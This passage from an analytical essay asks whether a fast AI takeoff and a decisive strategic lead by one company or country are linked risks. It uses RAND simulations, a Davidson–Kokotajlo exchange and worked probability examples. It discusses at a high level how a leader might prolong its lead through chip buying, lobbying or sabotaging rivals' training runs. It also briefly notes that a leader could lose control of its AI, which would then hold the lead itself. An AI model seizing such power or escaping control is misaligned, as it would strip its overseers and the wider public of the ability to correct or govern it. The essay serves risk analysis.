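RAND's runs are scenarios, not a forecast, and the share that reached the threshold of a 100-fold gap (40% to 60%) depends heavily on the range RAND chose for a, which was −0.3 to 0.5. In about five eighths of the runs, a is positive, which means that a technology gap tends to widen itself. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Roughly 78% of them reached the threshold, compared with about 5% of the runs with a negative a. The overall share would therefore have been only about 5% if RAND had assumed that copying always tends to close the technology gap.

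The upper limit of 0.5 also contains a guess about copying. RAND started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software progress, and took a fourfold speed-up. It then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying by rivals:

> 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth of software efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has measured the share that survives copying, so we can't use the model to predict whether rivals would keep up, only to work out what would follow if they didn't.

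The model also holds *a* constant for 20 years, whereas a software explosion on fixed chips would run out of improvements. This matters because large income gaps take years to develop. According to RAND's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years when the technology gap was self-reinforcing and 14.5 years when it wasn't, although the fastest runs took three. A software lead that lasted a few months would have to turn into a lead in hardware or industry to produce such a gap.

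RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where a was negative, but in only 12% where a was positive. Weaker action taken earlier often worked better than stronger action taken later. The model leaves out third countries and alliances, which might give a follower more ways to respond. RAND also states that an economic advantage of this kind doesn't imply the power to coerce anyone.

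### Could a six-month lead be enough?

In Forethought's article, Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage simply by outgrowing everyone else. It would first need more than half of world output, and the US has about a quarter. Davidson estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring the US share to about 70%. The leading country would then have to stop its own companies from selling technology that rivals could copy, even though those sales would make it richer. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

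Kokotajlo was more confident in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that at the speeds in *AI 2027*, even a fairly small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. He made the same comparison with military history as in 2019, reasoning that six months would be worth 50 years of progress if everything moved 100 times as fast as normal.

That comparison holds only if factories speed up as much as software. If only software advanced 100 times as fast, the leader would have 50 years of software progress but only six months of new equipment. Slow factories were also the basis of Davidson's main objection, that other countries could catch up after the software explosion ended.

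Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the followers. Davidson asked why copying a technology would speed up less than inventing it, since the copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining that only the leader had superintelligent AI, while human engineers elsewhere reverse-engineered its products at human speed. He agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the followers had equally good AI. For followers a few months behind, how much copying speeds up depends on how much worse their AI is than the leader's by then.

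They also disagreed about how fast industry could grow. Davidson's article considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

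Davidson later decided that this calculation was too pessimistic about the company, because the AI at the end of the software explosion would be much better at designing machines that build more machines. He still thought the company was unlikely to succeed, but he was less confident. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could develop something like nanobots (microscopic robots) in under three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories at once.

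The evidence on factories and supply chains favours Davidson, but it comes from human engineers using present methods, so it can't rule out the kind of technology Kokotajlo had in mind. A six-month lead looks decisive only if the software explosion also very quickly produces new ways of building things.

Even a bigger economy might not give a country control over others. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. But in a message Davidson posted in the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the US economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The US still can't dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

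Davidson accepted that the article had overlooked this. A reply in the same discussion was that such a large economic lead would eventually give the leader the technology to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. That is possible, but the leader would have to find and disable nearly every weapon, with little chance to test the plan beforehand. If the leader needed this capability to make its advantage decisive, its lead would have to last well beyond the software explosion.

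### How could a leader make a short lead last?

A leader can gain more time to finish building by delaying its rivals. Davidson suggests three ways a company could do this: buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation, and sabotaging its rivals.

If the leader used its software advantage to buy more chips, rivals couldn't erase its lead just by copying its software. The leader could outbid them because its better software would get more work out of each chip, and impressive demonstrations would attract investors. But chip owners would have to agree to sell, and some of them develop AI themselves. Chip suppliers might also prefer several customers. Davidson gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a strong monopoly on essential chipmaking machines, which could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the second developer instead.

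Kokotajlo replied that the leader could try to buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work with the leader instead. Davidson thought that replacing ASML would still take many months, because ASML had built its factories with years of output from its suppliers.

Lobbying could work within weeks and would need no new technology. A company could make the government depend on its services, then argue that any interference would damage the economy. One commenter on LessWrong imagined the company proposing that all American developers pool their chips to beat China, with its own models and managers quietly in charge. The government might accept such a plan, but it would also have strong national security reasons to take over the project, which would give the government the lead.

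Sabotage is the most worrying of the three because even a short lead could be enough for it. A leader that was far ahead in hacking for only a month could corrupt a rival's training runs or damage its data centres in that time. If this delayed the rival by a year, the leader would have time to start building factories and could attack again with even better AI. If the leader could block other developers for years, companies like ASML would no longer gain anything by waiting, which is why Davidson considered this possibility Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

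The leader would have to succeed against every close rival, including any that kept offline backups or had a government protecting them. An attack that failed or was discovered could provoke retaliation or persuade the remaining developers to pool their chips.

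## Are fast takeoff and a decisive lead one risk factor or two?

Slow factories, retaliation and cooperation among rivals could all stop a leader from turning faster progress into lasting power. Some people still treat a fast takeoff and a decisive lead as practically the same event. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they argue that once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available AI is at research. They conclude that whoever automates research first, even by a small margin, gains an advantage that nobody can overcome.

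A fast takeoff or a decisive lead could plausibly happen without the other, so an estimate of one is not necessarily an estimate of the other. The argument that they are a single risk factor leaves out chips and copying.

### A fast takeoff without a decisive lead

Several developers could automate their research at nearly the same time. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a deliberately simplified example. A fictional American company automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors, including some in China, start their own intelligence explosions within months. Power later becomes concentrated, but mainly because the US government fears that China's industry will overtake America's and merges all American AI development under one council.

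A follower that starts further behind could still keep up by copying. After correcting his argument about soft takeoffs, Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely developers share in a takeoff. Amodei has argued that self-improving AI could secure America's lead over China. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, doubts that it would secure the lead of today's developers.

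Followers may depend heavily on copying, but how heavily is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower catching up with a leader that has stopped. It uses figures proposed by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*: a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. In the model, for catching up to take 12 months, copying must supply 94% of the follower's progress at the start if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight.

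In this model, a follower six months behind would slow to a fifth of its previous pace if it suddenly lost all access to the leader's ideas. Nobody has measured this 80% drop directly, so the estimate is only as reliable as the proposed catch-up time. If it is roughly right, the same fast takeoff could leave a follower either months behind or too far behind to catch up, depending on whether the leader could keep its methods secret.

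*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, rivals' cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could keep a country from pulling far ahead. AI might help the leader block such attacks, but nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more. Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of a decisive lead could give rivals a reason to strike first. The leader might also lose control of its AI, and then the AI might have the lead instead of any country.

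Finally, a fast takeoff could come from a different feedback loop. In a "gradual" scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only once AI and robots also produce chips. Capabilities eventually double within months or less. No single developer would control that much industry.

### A decisive lead without an explosion

People have been looking for ways someone could gain a decisive lead without a very fast takeoff since at least Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). The main candidates today are rising costs, government centralisation and control of chips.

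*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how rising costs favour whoever is already ahead. A company with more compute builds better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. This can happen even if AI does none of the research. Forethought adds that frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, because developing a model costs an enormous amount while serving another customer costs little.

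*Capital and industry*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the data centres serving a single AI company will soon cost about $200 billion. A small company that made a breakthrough would probably still lose to the largest companies, which could copy the idea and run it at full scale before the small company had built enough data centres.

These arguments explain why few new companies can enter the market, but not why one of the large companies already in it would defeat the others, since several can afford the cost. Rising costs would produce a decisive lead only if mergers or bankruptcies then removed most of the rivals.

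A government could eliminate competition between domestic AI projects by ordering them to merge. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and suggests that a government might merge projects to improve security or pool their chips. The merged project would have a large lead at home. But because a merger would not slow foreign developers, the project would gain a decisive lead over them only if pooling the chips sped it up a lot or the government also held them back.

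Controlling chips is the most obvious way to hold them back. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) and China had 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, credits US export controls with helping to protect this advantage. Forethought suggests in its article on outgrowing the world that the US and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, could extend these controls and outgrow authoritarian countries. AI would have to speed up economic growth for this to work, but a software-only explosion would not be necessary.

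The American fivefold advantage in chips has so far left the best Chinese models only months behind, so control of chips would probably produce a decisive lead only if copying were also much more tightly controlled. Because the American chips belong to competing companies, this route is more likely to give a decisive lead to a country than to a company. In an exchange that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think this was plausible for smaller entities such as corporations.

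In RAND's simulations, 96% of the 100-fold income gaps came from runs with an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 cases, 80 came from a loop in which higher income paid for more hardware. These figures don't show that these other routes matter little, because in RAND's model "intelligence explosion" means only that a technology gap tends to widen itself. This could happen while AI progressed slowly, and it might not happen in a very fast takeoff if followers copied well enough.

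RAND's conclusion that an explosion is "sufficient but not necessary" for a decisive economic advantage is partly true by definition, because such gaps always keep growing in the model. We can't use the 96% to estimate how often a fast takeoff and a decisive lead would occur together.

### A worked example

We can use invented numbers to show how much the shared cause matters. Suppose a software-only explosion has a 50% chance. A fast takeoff has a 90% chance with an explosion and 10% without one. A decisive lead has a 50% chance with an explosion and 10% without one. Suppose also that once we know whether there is an explosion, neither outcome makes the other more or less likely.

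Overall, a fast takeoff then has a 50% chance and a decisive lead 30%. To find the chance of both, we add up the futures with and without an explosion:

> chance of both = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.23

The probability of both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead is 23%. Treating the two outcomes as independent would give 15% (50% times 30%), which is about a third too low. Treating them as one factor, by assuming that every decisive lead comes with a fast takeoff, would give 30%, which is about as far off in the other direction.

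Now suppose that capabilities spread so quickly that a decisive lead has only a 15% chance even if there is an explosion:

| | Weak diffusion | Strong diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive lead if there is an explosion | 50% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a fast takeoff | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a decisive lead | 30% | 12.5% |
| Chance of both, if we multiply | 15% | 6.25% |
| True chance of both | 23% | 7.25% |
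| Chance of both, if we treat them as one factor | 30% | 12.5% |

With strong diffusion, multiplying the probabilities of a fast takeoff and a decisive lead gives an estimate of the chance of both that is off by only one percentage point. The explosion still makes a fast takeoff far more likely, but it barely affects the chance of a decisive lead, so the two outcomes are nearly independent.

The size of the error follows from a short formula:

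> true chance of both − product = p(1 − p) × (f₁ − f₀) × (d₁ − d₀)

Here p is the chance of an explosion. The chance of a fast takeoff is f₁ with an explosion and f₀ without one, and d₁ and d₀ are the corresponding chances of a decisive lead. In the first case, the error is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. The error disappears if we are certain whether an explosion will happen, or if an explosion doesn't change the chance of one of the outcomes.

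By the same formula, the error would halve to 4 points if rising costs and control of chips increased the chance of a decisive lead without an explosion from 10% to 30% and left the chance with one at 50%. If a government would merge its country's AI projects only in response to an explosion, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario, this centralisation would raise d₁ but not d₀ and make the two outcomes more strongly correlated. If the government would merge them even without an explosion, both probabilities would rise.

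The example probably understates the connection in one respect, because it assumes that a decisive lead within an explosion is equally likely whether or not takeoff is fast. Faster progress turns the same time lag into a larger capability gap. If an explosion could produce a decisive lead only when takeoff was fast, the chance of both would be 25.5% with weak diffusion and 8% with strong diffusion.

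If we ignore the shared cause and treat a fast takeoff and a decisive lead as independent, we will underestimate the risk of a disaster that requires both and overestimate the risk of one that either could cause alone. In the first case in the table, the chance of at least one of the two happening is 57%, but assuming independence gives 65%.

### How scarce compute could pull the estimates apart

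Scarce compute makes a software-only intelligence explosion less likely, but it also makes owning chips a bigger advantage. It could therefore make a fast takeoff less likely but a decisive lead more likely.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that more training compute has driven most progress at the frontier, with only modest contributions from shared algorithms or any developer's own methods. Progress could therefore slow significantly if it had to rely more on better software. Developers would also be unlikely to stay ahead for long without rapidly growing supplies of compute.

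The evidence comes from a period when compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold and people did most of the research, so it may not apply to automated research on a fixed stock of chips. The same study finds that better methods have mainly made smaller, cheaper models more capable. This would help followers reproduce the leader's earlier capabilities, even if they couldn't match its latest model.

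Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scarce compute lowers the chance of an explosion in the weak-diffusion example from 50% to 20%, while the advantage of owning chips raises the chance of a decisive lead if there is no explosion from 10% to 30%. If everything else stays the same, the chance of a fast takeoff drops from 50% to 26%, but the chance of a decisive lead rises slightly, from 30% to 34%.

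The overall chance of a decisive lead might not rise. If owning chips raised the chance of a decisive lead without an explosion to only 15%, the overall chance would drop to 22%. It would rise only if the chance without an explosion were above 25%. That chance depends on how unequally developers or countries share the chips, and on whether anyone can stop the others from buying more.

### Which estimate should new evidence change?

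New evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen should change the estimates for both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead. Evidence only about what rivals would do, or how useful a lead would be, should change just the estimate for a decisive lead.

| New evidence | Fast takeoff | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to AI research are higher than expected | More likely | More likely |
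| Research needs more compute than expected | Less likely | Could be more or less likely |
| Followers copy advances faster than expected | Little change | Less likely |
| The leader's unreleased models are further ahead than expected | Little change | More likely |
| Armies and factories take longer than expected to use better AI | Little change | Less likely |

Evidence about returns shouldn't change the estimates for a fast takeoff and a decisive lead by the same amount. Suppose a new measurement of r raises the chance of an explosion from 50% to 70%. In the weak-diffusion example, the chance of a fast takeoff rises by 16 points, from 50% to 66%, and the chance of a decisive lead rises by 8 points, from 30% to 38%. With strong diffusion, the chance of a fast takeoff rises just as much, but the chance of a decisive lead rises by only one point, to 13.5%. Two people could agree on what the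 measurement means for takeoff speed and reasonably disagree about how much it raises the chance of a decisive lead.

Copying could also affect takeoff speed. Developers that share ideas avoid repeating one another's work, so secrecy might slow the field while helping the leader stay ahead. This effect would be small if the leader's own AI made nearly all of its discoveries.

A speed-up at one company, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, can affect both estimates for different reasons. It makes a fast takeoff more likely if AI caused it and the effect will grow. Its effect on the chance of a decisive lead also depends on the company's rivals, because the company's lead grows unless they sped up at least as much at the same time.

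The estimated chance of a decisive lead could change without any news about AI research. For example, if countries found reliable ways to protect their nuclear forces from a technologically superior attacker, the AI leader would find it harder to dominate them, however quickly its AI improved.
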